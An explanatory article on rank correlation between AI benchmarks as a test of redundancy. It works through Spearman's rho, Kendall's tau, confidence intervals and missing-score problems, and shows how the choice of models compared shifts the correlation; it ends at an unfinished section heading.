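# Rank Correlation Between AI Benchmarks as a Test of Redundancy, and How It Depends on the Models Compared

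## How two benchmarks are compared by the way they rank models

Rank correlation is a number that measures how similarly two lists order the same things. In AI evaluation, the things are models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and each list ranks them by their scores on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as five hundred mathematics problems scored by the percentage solved. When two benchmarks put the same models in nearly the same order, researchers often call one of them redundant, because anyone who knew one ranking could guess most of the other.

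The comparison starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Each column is a score vector, the list of scores that a benchmark gives to a set of models. To compare two benchmarks, a researcher takes their columns and keeps the rows that have an entry in both. The models in those rows are the model population of the comparison. Usually nobody designs this population, because many scores are missing from the table. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, found the table mostly empty for physical AI, the branch concerned with robots and spatial perception. They had to add 159 scores from their own test runs to get a usable table of 51 models and 12 benchmarks.

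A correlation therefore describes a pair of benchmarks in a particular population of models. It can change with the choice of models, even if every test item stays the same. For example, across a whole primary school, height and vocabulary rank pupils in much the same order, because both grow with age. Within a single class, where pupils are about the same age, most of that agreement disappears.

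The school example also shows the difference between redundancy and construct overlap, which people tend to confuse when they call benchmarks "redundant". Redundancy is how well someone could recover one benchmark's results from another's in a given model population. A construct is the ability or tendency a benchmark is meant to measure, and construct overlap is the extent to which two benchmarks measure the same construct. Height is a fair guide to vocabulary across the school, so the two measurements have some redundancy but no construct overlap.

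### Why people compare rankings

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call this practice benchmark agreement testing. It is often used to support a new benchmark. *PetriBench* (2026) presents a test of reasoning about systems that change step by step, and compares its ranking of models with those of three indices from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes composite scores for AI models. The paper reports strong Spearman correlations and takes them as evidence that the test measures broad reasoning ability rather than producing a ranking peculiar to itself.

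Other researchers want a faster or cheaper substitute for an existing evaluation. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of people who compare their answers, and several automatic benchmarks aim to reproduce that ranking without human votes. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested such benchmarks on 23 models. Arena-Hard's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.905 with the human ranking. All of the automatic benchmarks agreed with the Arena less well than their makers had reported at release, perhaps partly because the set of models was different.

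A subset of a benchmark's items can also stand in for the whole benchmark. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) shortened 70 benchmarks and checked whether the models kept their order. The ranking from a fifth of the items correlated at 0.930 with the ranking from all of them, and the ranking from half the items correlated at 0.969. Both figures are averages over four ways of choosing the items.

A different worry is that averaging several benchmarks into one score may count a single ability more than once. Navasardyan and Davtyan note that Google's report on its robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 contains four tests of whether a model can point to the right place in an image. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) made a similar complaint about the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that combines six benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (exam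 questions from 14 subjects), correlate at 0.96 over 4,576 models, so the leaderboard gives double weight to what is nearly one signal.

Developers sometimes want a new benchmark to have a low correlation with existing ones, because this suggests that it measures something new. *ProactBench* (2026) presents a test of whether an assistant looks beyond what the user asked for. Across 16 models, its Recovery part had an average correlation of 0.51 with six standard benchmarks, while those six had an average correlation of 0.83 with one another. The developers inferred that Recovery is not just another proxy for benchmark performance. A very noisy test would also have a low correlation, so the inference needs evidence that the Recovery scores are stable.

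### The same number as good news and bad news

*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced the word "concurrence" for agreement between benchmarks in how they rank modelling approaches. Researchers in question answering had spent years tuning their methods on a few popular datasets, especially SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and their progress might not have carried over to other datasets. Liu and colleagues took 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020, trained each one from scratch on each of 32 benchmarks, and correlated the results. They were therefore comparing methods, whereas most current comparisons use finished models that take every test without further training. Among six benchmarks with human-written questions, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation explained below, ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. They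 took this as evidence that the improvements held broadly.

One of their exceptions shows that agreement between two benchmarks can depend on which models are compared. ReCoRD, a fill-in-the-blank reading test, excludes every question that a strong earlier model called SAN answered correctly. Its rankings agreed poorly with SQuAD's among models weaker than SAN and well among stronger ones.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, applied the same method to compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. They ranked six modelling approaches on 18 test splits from four datasets, all of which other researchers use to test this ability. The average tau over the 153 pairs of splits was 0.22, and only 10 pairs passed the cut-off for high agreement. The average was 0.54 between splits of human-written datasets and 0.22 between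 splits of machine-generated ones. A shared source of data predicted agreement better than a shared definition of compositionality did. Sun and colleagues saw the low agreement as a problem, because tests of the same ability should lead to the same conclusions.

Later researchers interpret high agreement between benchmarks differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 within categories such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 across them. It cites this as the motivation for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which sums up a model in a single number. Sha and Zhao, like Navasardyan and Davtyan, treat strong agreement as a defect of the suite. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averages a benchmark's rank correlations with its peers in the same domain and treats the result, which it calls ranking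 consistency, as a mark of quality. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) computes the same kind of average but calls it redundancy.

Whether a high rank correlation between two benchmarks is desirable depends on what someone needs them for. A correlation of 0.9 between a new coding test and an established one helps a developer show that the new test measures coding. It also suggests that a laboratory paying to run both may learn little from the second.

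### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau on six models

Charles Spearman published his coefficient in 1904. To compute it, one replaces every score with its rank, 1 for the best model, and takes the difference d between each model's two ranks. With n models and no ties, Spearman's rho is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose six models have these scores on benchmarks A and B:

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Rank on A | Rank on B | d | d² |
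|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 85 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 80 | 72 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 50 | 42 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so rho = 1 − (6 × 12) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. If the rankings were identical, the sum would be 0 and rho would be 1, and if B reversed the order of A, the sum would be 70 and rho would be −1. When models tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and rho is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, the Pearson correlation gives the same result as the short formula.

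Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, works with pairs of models. Let C be the number of pairs that both benchmarks order alike and D the number that they order oppositely. Then

tau = (C − D) / (n × (n − 1) / 2)

Six models form 15 pairs. The benchmarks order four of these pairs differently (models 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 4 and 5, 4 and 6) and the other 11 the same way, so tau = (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) explain in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* that tau equals 2p − 1, where p is the chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the same order on both lists. Here p is 11/15, so the benchmarks agree on 73% of pairs, even though a tau of 0.47 sounds like weak agreement.

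A single model that moves a long way affects rho and tau differently. Suppose B had kept A's order except that model 1 fell from first place to fifth. Four pairs would again be in the wrong order, and tau would still be 0.47. But the squared differences would now add up to 20, because the fall of four places alone contributes 16, and rho would drop to 0.43. A low rho can therefore come from one model that moves far or from small disagreements all over the list, and telling which requires looking at the ranks.

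### Why ranks and not raw scores

The third common coefficient, Pearson's r, uses the scores themselves. With x and y for a model's scores on the two benchmarks, and each deviation measured from that benchmark's average,

r = sum of (x deviation × y deviation) / √(sum of x deviations² × sum of y deviations²)

Pearson's r measures how close the points of a scatter plot lie to a straight line. Benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, and average scores on the 12 physical-AI benchmarks of Navasardyan and Davtyan run from 30 to 82 points. A uniform shift or stretch of the scale does not change Pearson's r, so the difference in difficulty alone would not rule it out. But the relation between scores on an easy benchmark and a hard one usually follows a curve, which a measure of straight-line fit does not capture well.

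Five hypothetical models score 2, 6, 20, 45 and 70 on a hard benchmark and 40, 75, 92, 96 and 97 on an easy one. The two weakest models differ by 4 points on the hard benchmark and 35 on the easy one. The two strongest differ by 25 points on the hard benchmark but only 1 on the easy one, because their easy-benchmark scores are already near the maximum, which researchers call saturation. Both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, so Spearman's rho is 1, but Pearson's r is only 0.74 because the relationship between the scores is curved. Epoch AI gives this kind of curve as its reason for using Spearman's coefficient.

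*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives the general rule that both rank coefficients stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores. Squaring the scores on benchmark A, taking their logarithms or turning them into odds doesn't change how the models rank. But if several models tie at 100%, the scores no longer show their order, and converting them to ranks cannot recover it.

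The drawback of this robustness is that ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. On benchmark A, the third model scored 80 and the fourth scored 60. If the third had scored 60.1, its lead would have been only 0.1 points, or one item on a test of 1,000 equally weighted items, but every rank, and therefore rho, would have stayed the same. Conversely, if two benchmarks rank six models identically, swapping two neighbouring models on one benchmark lowers rho from 1 to 0.94, whether those models were 0.1 points apart or 20.

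A shortened benchmark can rank every model correctly and still misstate all their scores, which is a serious problem for someone who needs the actual scores. *Random Is Almost Enough?* found that most leading methods of shortening a benchmark preserve rankings well at moderate lengths, so it uses the average error in points as its main measure.

### How Spearman, Pearson and Kendall differ in size

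For the six models in the example, Pearson's r is 0.94, while rho is 0.66 and tau is 0.47. Both benchmarks have a wide gap between the three strong models and the three weak ones, and this gap largely determines Pearson's r. The models' order within each group differs between the benchmarks, but these differences involve only a few points, so they have little effect on r.

The Spearman correlation can also be higher than the Pearson correlation. *DR-Arena* (2026) describes an automatic method for ranking research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write reports. Across six systems, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 and a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with scores from human votes. With six systems and no ties, a Spearman correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap of one pair of neighbours. The gaps between the scores matched much less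 well than the order did. The paper describes the relation between the two sets of scores as linear, which the Pearson correlation supports only in part.

Hauke and Kossowski (2011), in *Comparison of Values of Pearson's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients*, found that the two coefficients can differ even in sign. In data on 3,056 Polish communes, the birth rate and the size of the working-age population had a statistically significant positive Spearman correlation but a slightly negative Pearson correlation that was not significant.

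When scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, there is a fixed conversion. Xu and colleagues give the values that the rank coefficients approach as the number of data points grows:

rho = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2)

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

For r = 0.9, these formulas give a rho of about 0.89 and a tau of about 0.71. Rho stays close to r over the whole range, while tau is well below both except near 0 and 1. Perlitz and colleagues found a similar gap in real benchmark scores, with Pearson's r about 0.2 above Kendall's tau across many pairs of benchmarks.

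The conversion is only a guide, because model populations often fall into clumps rather than a bell curve. For the six models, it would turn the Pearson correlation of 0.94 into a rho of 0.94 and a tau of 0.78, but the true values are 0.66 and 0.47. Without assumptions about the distribution, the link between rho and tau is loose. Under the inequalities that Xu and colleagues cite, a tau of 0.8 across many models is compatible with any rho from 0.70 to 0.98.

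Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients also differ in how much they vary from sample to sample. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2024) simulated samples of 5 to 1,000 in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*. For normal data, the two coefficients had similar expected values, but Spearman's varied more, especially when the correlation was strong. Pearson's varied more when the data had heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a bell curve would produce.

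### Cut-offs in use

Most papers use a cut-off for the correlation coefficient to decide whether two benchmarks agree, but Perlitz and colleagues found no common standard for choosing it.

Yilmaz and colleagues report that researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, customarily treat two rankings as effectively equivalent when tau reaches 0.9. Sanderson and Soboroff had already warned in *Problems with Kendall's Tau* (2007) that such fixed thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. Liu and colleagues later set a tau threshold of 0.8 as "a rough guideline", and added that interpreting concurrence often requires more than a single overall correlation.

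Sun and colleagues started from that 0.8 cut-off. When they retrained the same approaches with different random seeds and compared each test split with itself across runs, the average tau was only 0.76. Two different splits can't reasonably be expected to agree better than a split agrees with itself, so they lowered the cut-off to 0.7, roughly 90% of the self-agreement. This cut-off has the clearest derivation of those in use, but it is specific to their six approaches and 18 splits. Qian and colleagues also use 0.7, for an average of several taus, but they stipulate it without deriving it.

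Navasardyan and Davtyan call benchmarks substitutes when Spearman's rho is above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues treat two rankings as nearly identical only when both Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients reach 0.95. They credit this threshold to Hauke and Kossowski, whose article does not contain it. The article compares coefficients on Polish regional statistics and ends with a warning against overinterpreting Spearman's.

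The table puts the cut-offs on a common scale by means of the formulas for normal data.

| Source | Verdict above the line | Stated cut-off | As rho | As tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom reported by Yilmaz and colleagues | Effectively equivalent | tau 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nearly identical | rho 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Liu and colleagues | High concurrence | tau 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
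| Sun and colleagues | High concurrence | tau 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Qian and colleagues | High consistency | mean tau 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan | Substitutes | rho 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The two cut-offs of 0.8 differ widely in strictness. A tau of 0.8 means that the benchmarks order one pair of models in ten differently, while a rho of 0.8 corresponds to about one pair in five. Readers therefore need to know which coefficient was used to interpret a correlation "above 0.8". The 0.95 cut-off used by Zhang and colleagues is almost equivalent to the 0.8 used by Liu and colleagues.

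### Measures that give more weight to the top

Rho and tau give a mistake at the bottom of the list the same weight as a mistake at the top, but many leaderboard readers care mainly about the best few models. Researchers in information retrieval ran into this problem early because they also rank systems by test scores.

Yilmaz and colleagues show that tau and rho can be the same whether the errors are among the best systems or the worst. In their example, eight systems have the true order 1 to 8. One method misorders the best four, ranking the systems 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8. Another misorders the worst four, ranking them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Tau is 0.64 and rho is 0.79 for both. The alternative they propose, AP correlation, takes each system from second place down and finds the share of the systems ranked above it that truly belong there. It then averages these shares and rescales the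 result to run from −1 to 1. An error near the top lowers the result more because the share is taken over fewer systems. AP correlation is 0.24 for the first method and 0.77 for the second.

Such cases occur in real data. Yilmaz and colleagues compared a way of evaluating search systems that takes very little effort with the full evaluation. Tau was 0.733 over all the systems and 0.955 among the ten worst. Among the ten best it was −0.378, which means their order was closer to reversed than to correct.

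Gao and Oard, in *A Head-Weighted Gap-Sensitive Correlation Coefficient*, proposed a measure that works like AP correlation but weights each pair of systems by the difference between their scores, which ranks discard. To test it, they took 61 search systems and swapped five randomly chosen pairs, repeating this 50 times. When the swapped systems differed significantly, the new measure averaged 0.65 and AP correlation 0.68. When the differences were not significant, the averages were 0.97 and 0.92. Compared with AP correlation, a swap lowers the new measure more when the difference is significant and less when it may be due to chance. The new measure assumes that a difference of two points means twice as much as a difference of one, which rank coefficients do not assume.

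Rank-biased overlap, from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, measures how much the tops of two lists have in common. It takes the fraction of items shared by the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these fractions with weights that shrink with depth at a rate set by a parameter. It also works on lists that contain partly different items, so it can compare leaderboards that cover different models. On benchmarks A and B from the example, the shared fractions for the top one to the top six are 0, 1/2, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 1. The same three models lead on both benchmarks, but a different one ranks first on each.

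## What a correlation over few models can show

The sample size for a correlation between two benchmarks is the number of models tested on both. If only five models were, the correlation has five data points, even if each benchmark has thousands of items. Such small comparisons are common. Perlitz and colleagues mention a new benchmark whose developers checked it against an established one using six models. A correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and WideSearch, a test of large-scale web research, is based on only five.

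### How often unrelated benchmarks agree

Five models can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. If two benchmarks are unrelated, all 120 orders are equally likely on the second, whatever order the first gives. One of them matches the first benchmark's order exactly, which gives a rho of 1, and four differ from it only by a swap of two neighbouring models, which gives a rho of 0.9. Two unrelated benchmarks therefore reach a rho of at least 0.9 in 5 cases out of 120, or about 4% of the time. They reach at least 0.7 in 14 cases, or about 12%.

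*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests models in multi-turn conversations in European languages, compared its ranking of five models with four other rankings. Kendall's tau was 0.60 with LMArena (the newer name of Chatbot Arena), 0.40 with the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Five models form only ten pairs, so reversing the order of a single pair changes tau by 0.2. If two benchmarks were unrelated, tau would still be 0.60 or higher about 12% of the time. These values are therefore too weak to establish that the new test is closest to everyday chat and furthest from web search, and the paper rightly calls them "descriptive rather than significant".

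With more models there are too many orders to list, so a permutation test shuffles one ranking thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled version agrees with the other ranking at least as well as the original did. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI can predict the effects of changing a company, used this test to compare its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. Rho was 0.92, and the permutation test gave a probability of 0.0002 over 10,000 shuffles.

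That result makes it very unlikely that the two rankings are unrelated, but it doesn't show that the correlation would be close to 0.92 over other models. Hardly anyone expects two benchmarks of general usefulness to be completely unrelated, so ruling out a correlation of zero adds little. Someone who wants to drop a benchmark needs to know how high the correlation is.

### A confidence interval for rho

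A confidence interval gives the range of correlations that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. The usual method for correlations goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Because rho cannot exceed 1, an observed value of 0.9 has little room to be too low and a lot of room to be too high. Fisher's transformation stretches the ends of the scale so that the uncertainty becomes roughly symmetrical:

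z = ½ × ln((1 + rho) / (1 − rho))

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed a standard error for z when the correlation is Spearman's. With n models it is

SE = √((1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3))

The 95% interval for z runs from z − 1.96 × SE to z + 1.96 × SE. Substituting each limit for z in (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) converts it back into a correlation.

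Suppose two benchmarks have a rho of 0.8 over 10 models. Then z is 1.10 and the standard error is √(1.32/7) = 0.43, so the interval for z runs from 0.25 to 1.95, which corresponds to a rho between 0.24 and 0.96. The benchmarks could be anything from weakly related to near duplicates. With 50 models, the standard error falls to 0.17 and the interval for rho narrows to between 0.65 and 0.89.

The table shows how the interval shrinks as the number of models grows. The middle column gives the standard deviation of rho between two unrelated benchmarks, which is 1/√(n − 1) for n models.

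| Models | Typical size of a chance correlation | 95% interval for an observed rho of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.46 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

Even the 51 models of Navasardyan and Davtyan would leave an interval about 0.24 wide around their cut-off of 0.8.

Bonett and Wright checked their formula by simulating 20,000 samples for each combination of correlation and sample size. For true correlations up to 0.95, the 95% interval contained the true value in 94.0% to 95.8% of samples. An older formula did worse at the high correlations that matter for redundancy, and at 0.95 its intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. But the smallest simulated samples had 20 data points, so the rows for 5, 10 and 15 models are extrapolations, and the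 one for 5 is little more than an illustration. Their formula also assumes that the scores are normally distributed, or would be after some increasing transformation, so it is less reliable when the models' scores form clusters.

The same paper calculates how many data points a given precision requires. An interval 0.2 wide around a rho of 0.8 takes 72 models, and one 0.1 wide takes 269. Around a rho of 0.9, the same widths take 27 and 86, because high correlations vary less from sample to sample. Switching to Kendall's tau does not reduce the number of models needed. A rho of 0.8 is equivalent to a tau of about 0.6, which takes 73 models for an interval 0.2 wide. An interval of that width takes only 27 models around a tau of 0.8, but that is a stronger correlation than a rho of 0.8.

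All these intervals treat the models as a random sample from a larger population. If someone only wants to know how similarly two benchmarks rank five particular models, rho describes those five and there is no sampling error. But a claim that a benchmark is redundant is usually meant to let people skip it for models that haven't been tested yet. The five models are then a sample from a larger population, but usually not a random one.

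The interval also doesn't account for the choice of test items. For *RehearsalBench*, the formula gives a range of 0.67 to 0.98 around the observed 0.92. But leaving out two of the real changes, both at US banks, lowered rho to 0.73 with the same 12 models. Five of the models scored almost equally on the real changes, so small differences were enough to reorder them. The paper's own interval has the observed value as its upper limit, since resampling could lower a rho of 0.92 much more easily than raise it. That interval holds the benchmark's ranking fixed and so ignores noise in the benchmark scores.

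### Small samples add noise, and searching adds inflation

Small samples of models make rho less predictable, but they don't make benchmarks look more alike on average. Between unrelated benchmarks, the average rho is zero for any number of models, because every possible order has a reverse with the opposite rho. Between related benchmarks, a small sample lowers the average slightly. If the scores are normally distributed and rho would settle at 0.89 over very many models, it averages 0.84 over samples of ten models and 0.80 over samples of five.

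If a researcher chooses one pair of benchmarks in advance and computes one correlation over a few models, the result is noisy but not inflated. Computing many correlations and reporting the highest inflates the result.

Suppose a researcher has scores for five models on a new benchmark and looks for its closest match among 100 others, all unrelated to it and to one another. Each candidate has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking the models in the same order. The chance that none of them does is (119/120)^100 = 0.43, so the chance of at least one perfect match (a rho of 1) is about 0.57. The chance of at least one rho of 0.9 or higher is 0.99. With ten models, the chance of a perfect match among the 100 drops to about 1 in 36,000.

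Searching a correlation matrix for its highest value is even riskier, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of benchmarks. Twenty benchmarks form 190 pairs. If all twenty are unrelated and have scores for the same five models, the probability that at least two of them give identical rankings is 81%. This is the birthday problem with 120 possible orders instead of 365 days.

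Real benchmarks are mostly related to each other, so the calculation overstates how often a good match is pure luck. But chance can still inflate the best match. If a benchmark has a true correlation of about 0.7 with each of thirty others, the highest of the thirty observed correlations will probably be above 0.7 by chance, and it will tend to fall when recomputed on new models.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) shows how far predictions can fall short of their expected accuracy. The paper tests ways of choosing a few benchmarks to run and predicting a model's other scores from them. One method uses correlations across models that have already been evaluated to pick the benchmarks that should explain the most variance in all the others. Smola compared the expected R², the share of the variance in scores that the predictions explain, with the R² on models held back from the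 calculation.

One table had scores for 5,452 models on all 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam-style knowledge test, with none missing. For five chosen subjects, the expected R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920. Another table, BenchPress, covered 83 models and 49 benchmarks, but only about a third of its cells were filled. For five chosen benchmarks, the expected R² was 0.756 and the actual R² was −0.085, which is worse than guessing the average score every time. No method of choosing benchmarks did significantly better than picking them at random. On a third table, of 118 models and 114 benchmarks, careful selection worked when Smola used nine tenths of the models to estimate the correlations. When he used one tenth, about a dozen models, every method he ran did about as well as random choice.

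Picking benchmarks whose correlations look high by chance explains only part of that shortfall. The prediction formula uses the same poorly estimated correlations as the selection, so it would make errors even with benchmarks chosen in advance. In practice the two problems usually occur together, because anyone who replaces a benchmark with its closest match also uses the estimated correlation to judge the replacement.

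A researcher can guard against this by testing the chosen pair on new models, as Smola did, or by correcting for the number of comparisons tried. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) made such a correction in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. They ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models and tried 18 ways of grouping the tests to see which explained the agreement between tests. Because the best of 18 groupings could look good by chance, they shuffled the test labels many times, applied each shuffle to all 18 groupings and used the results to adjust each p-value.

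Dementaviciute and colleagues found an average rho of 0.25 among the eight tests they considered reliable. With 15 models, the standard error of a single correlation near zero is about 0.27, which they judged precise enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. Eight tests form 28 pairs, but all 28 correlations come from the same 15 models, so their average is much less certain than the average of 28 independent correlations. To check for this, they also recomputed the agreement with each model left out in turn.

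### What BenchBench found

Perlitz and colleagues measured how much the choice of models matters in real comparisons. Their paper, which also appeared as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, analyses over 40 benchmarks with results up to January 2024. It comes with a software package called BenchBench.

One study computed Kendall's tau between pairs of benchmarks over many subsets of the available models. Tau varied more from subset to subset when the subsets were smaller. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. (MT-Bench is a set of two-part questions whose answers a language model grades.) Someone who applied the cut-off of 0.8 used by Liu and colleagues could have concluded either that these two benchmarks agree or that they don't, depending on the subset.

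Agreement also depended on which models were in the subset. When Perlitz and colleagues compared only the top 5, 10 or 15 models, agreement changed with the number. Pairs of benchmarks often agreed well over a wide range of models but poorly over the best few, and they almost never had the same top three. Perlitz and colleagues also compared sets of neighbouring models in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh, with random subsets of the same size. Tau was lower for the neighbours, and the difference was largest in small subsets. This effect is separate from sampling noise, which spreads results in both directions. Comparing neighbours lowers the average tau, so averaging over more sets of neighbours would not remove the effect.

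When Perlitz and colleagues split the models by strength, tau was just under 0.5 among the weakest, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 among the strongest. The weakest models' scores were also the most spread out, which may partly explain their higher tau. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from this pattern.

The choice of established benchmark, or reference, also made a large difference. The second version of AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, agreed closely with Chatbot Arena but only moderately with MT-Bench, although people regard those two references as tests of similar abilities. A developer who tries several references and reports the best one is therefore doing a small version of the search described above.

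The paper makes four recommendations:

- Combine all suitable reference benchmarks into one, by averaging how often each model beats the others.
- Use at least ten models, preferably more, and choose them at random from the whole range of sizes, architectures and training methods.
- Report agreement at several levels of detail, for example over groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models as well as over the whole range.
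- Judge a benchmark's agreement by comparing it with the agreement that other benchmarks reach with the same reference, instead of using a fixed cut-off.

Perlitz and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference and models contributes to the instability. The standard deviation of the measured agreement was 0.31 with arbitrary choices and 0.10 with their recommendations. This is good evidence that the procedure makes results more repeatable, but not that the resulting correlation is the right one for a particular decision. A company choosing between the three best models needs to know whether the benchmarks agree on those three, and a stable correlation over the whole range of models doesn't show that.

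Some of the numbers in the procedure are arbitrary as well. Perlitz and colleagues leave out pairs of benchmarks with fewer than five models in common, which is a very low bar given how easily five models agree by chance. Their minimum of ten models is better, but it still leaves an interval of 0.24 to 0.96 around a rho of 0.8. (The BenchBench leaderboard, which ranks benchmarks by their agreement with a reference, uses random subsets of 20.)

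The replacement for a fixed cut-off is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a benchmark's agreement with the reference lies above or below the average of its peers. Any benchmark with a z-score above −1 counts as agreeing with the reference. If the peers' values follow a bell curve, about 84% of them pass. A benchmark can pass because its peers agree poorly with the reference. If the peers have an average tau of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tau of 0.42 counts as agreement, although the benchmark orders 29% of model pairs differently from the reference. The z-score is useful for spotting a benchmark that agrees unusually little with the reference, but it cannot show that two benchmarks are interchangeable.

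### Missing scores and the overlap between benchmarks

A large table of scores doesn't guarantee large samples, because a correlation can only use models that have taken both benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks and found that only 7.6% of the cells had an entry. After merging duplicates and removing models and benchmarks with few scores, they had 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. (The BenchPress table in Smola's experiment is an earlier version of this collection.)

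The overlap between two benchmarks shrinks faster than coverage does. If the filled cells were scattered at random, a model would have scores on both benchmarks with a probability of 0.233², or about 5%, so the two would share between four and five of the 84 models on average. In practice, popular models tend to have scores on popular benchmarks, which gives some pairs a much larger overlap. Still, Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a pair often shares only 5 to 12 models.

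Epoch AI's data have the same problem. The version described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. It has 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about 81% of the model-benchmark combinations still have no score. Epoch AI requires at least five shared models to compute a correlation between two benchmarks.

Each cell of a correlation matrix may describe a different set of models. One correlation might come from 60 models released over three years, and the one next to it from eight recent models by large companies. The second would have a much wider confidence interval. If the first is 0.9 and the second 0.6, the cause could be the benchmarks, chance or the difference between the two sets of models. A coloured grid of correlations doesn't show these differences, so every cell looks equally reliable.

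The correlations in such a matrix are sometimes inconsistent with each other. If benchmark A has a rho of 0.9 with both B and C, and all three correlations use the same models, then the rho between B and C must be at least 0.62. When each pair uses its own set of models, the rho between B and C can be 0.3 or even negative, and no single population of models could produce all three values. Smola's program mathematically adjusts such matrices to make the correlations compatible, which lets later calculations run but doesn't supply the missing scores.

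One solution is to use only models with scores on every benchmark, so that all the correlations are computed over the same models. This makes the table much smaller. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, the largest group of models with complete scores had 42 members for 4 benchmarks, 11 for 7 and only 6 for 13. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) started from 588 models and 49 benchmarks in Epoch AI's data and found a complete block of just 32 models and 4 benchmarks.

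For a larger part of the same data, *The Evaluation Blind Spot* filled each gap with the benchmark's average score. This keeps every model in the table but distorts the correlations. Suppose two benchmarks each have scores for 40 models, share 20 of them and have a correlation of 0.8 over those 20. Filling the gaps lowers the correlation to about 0.4, because the 40 models that took only one of the benchmarks are assigned the average score on the other. If the benchmarks shared all 40 models, a correlation of 0.8 would stay the same. This method therefore makes benchmarks that cover the same models look more alike than benchmarks that don't, regardless of what they test.

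More refined methods estimate all the correlations together from the incomplete table. Smola uses one for sparse data. It assumes that, given the known scores, the others are missing at random. Smola considers this unlikely, since a model's age, developer and popularity affect which benchmarks people run it on. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise found that newer models often have scores on different benchmarks from older ones.

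*One Capability or Many?* (2026) handles the problem more carefully than most papers. It treats the number of models that two benchmarks share as the sample size of their correlation, and it leaves out benchmarks with scores for fewer than 60 models. Every remaining pair shares more than 100 models, which keeps the standard error of each correlation below about 0.1. The main correlation matrix uses the 96 models that have scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the average rho is 0.79. Readers can compare these correlations with one another because they all come from the same models. But they describe only models that somebody chose to run on all 12 benchmarks, out of the 421 with enough scores to be in the study.

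## How capability tiers and spread raise or lower the correlation

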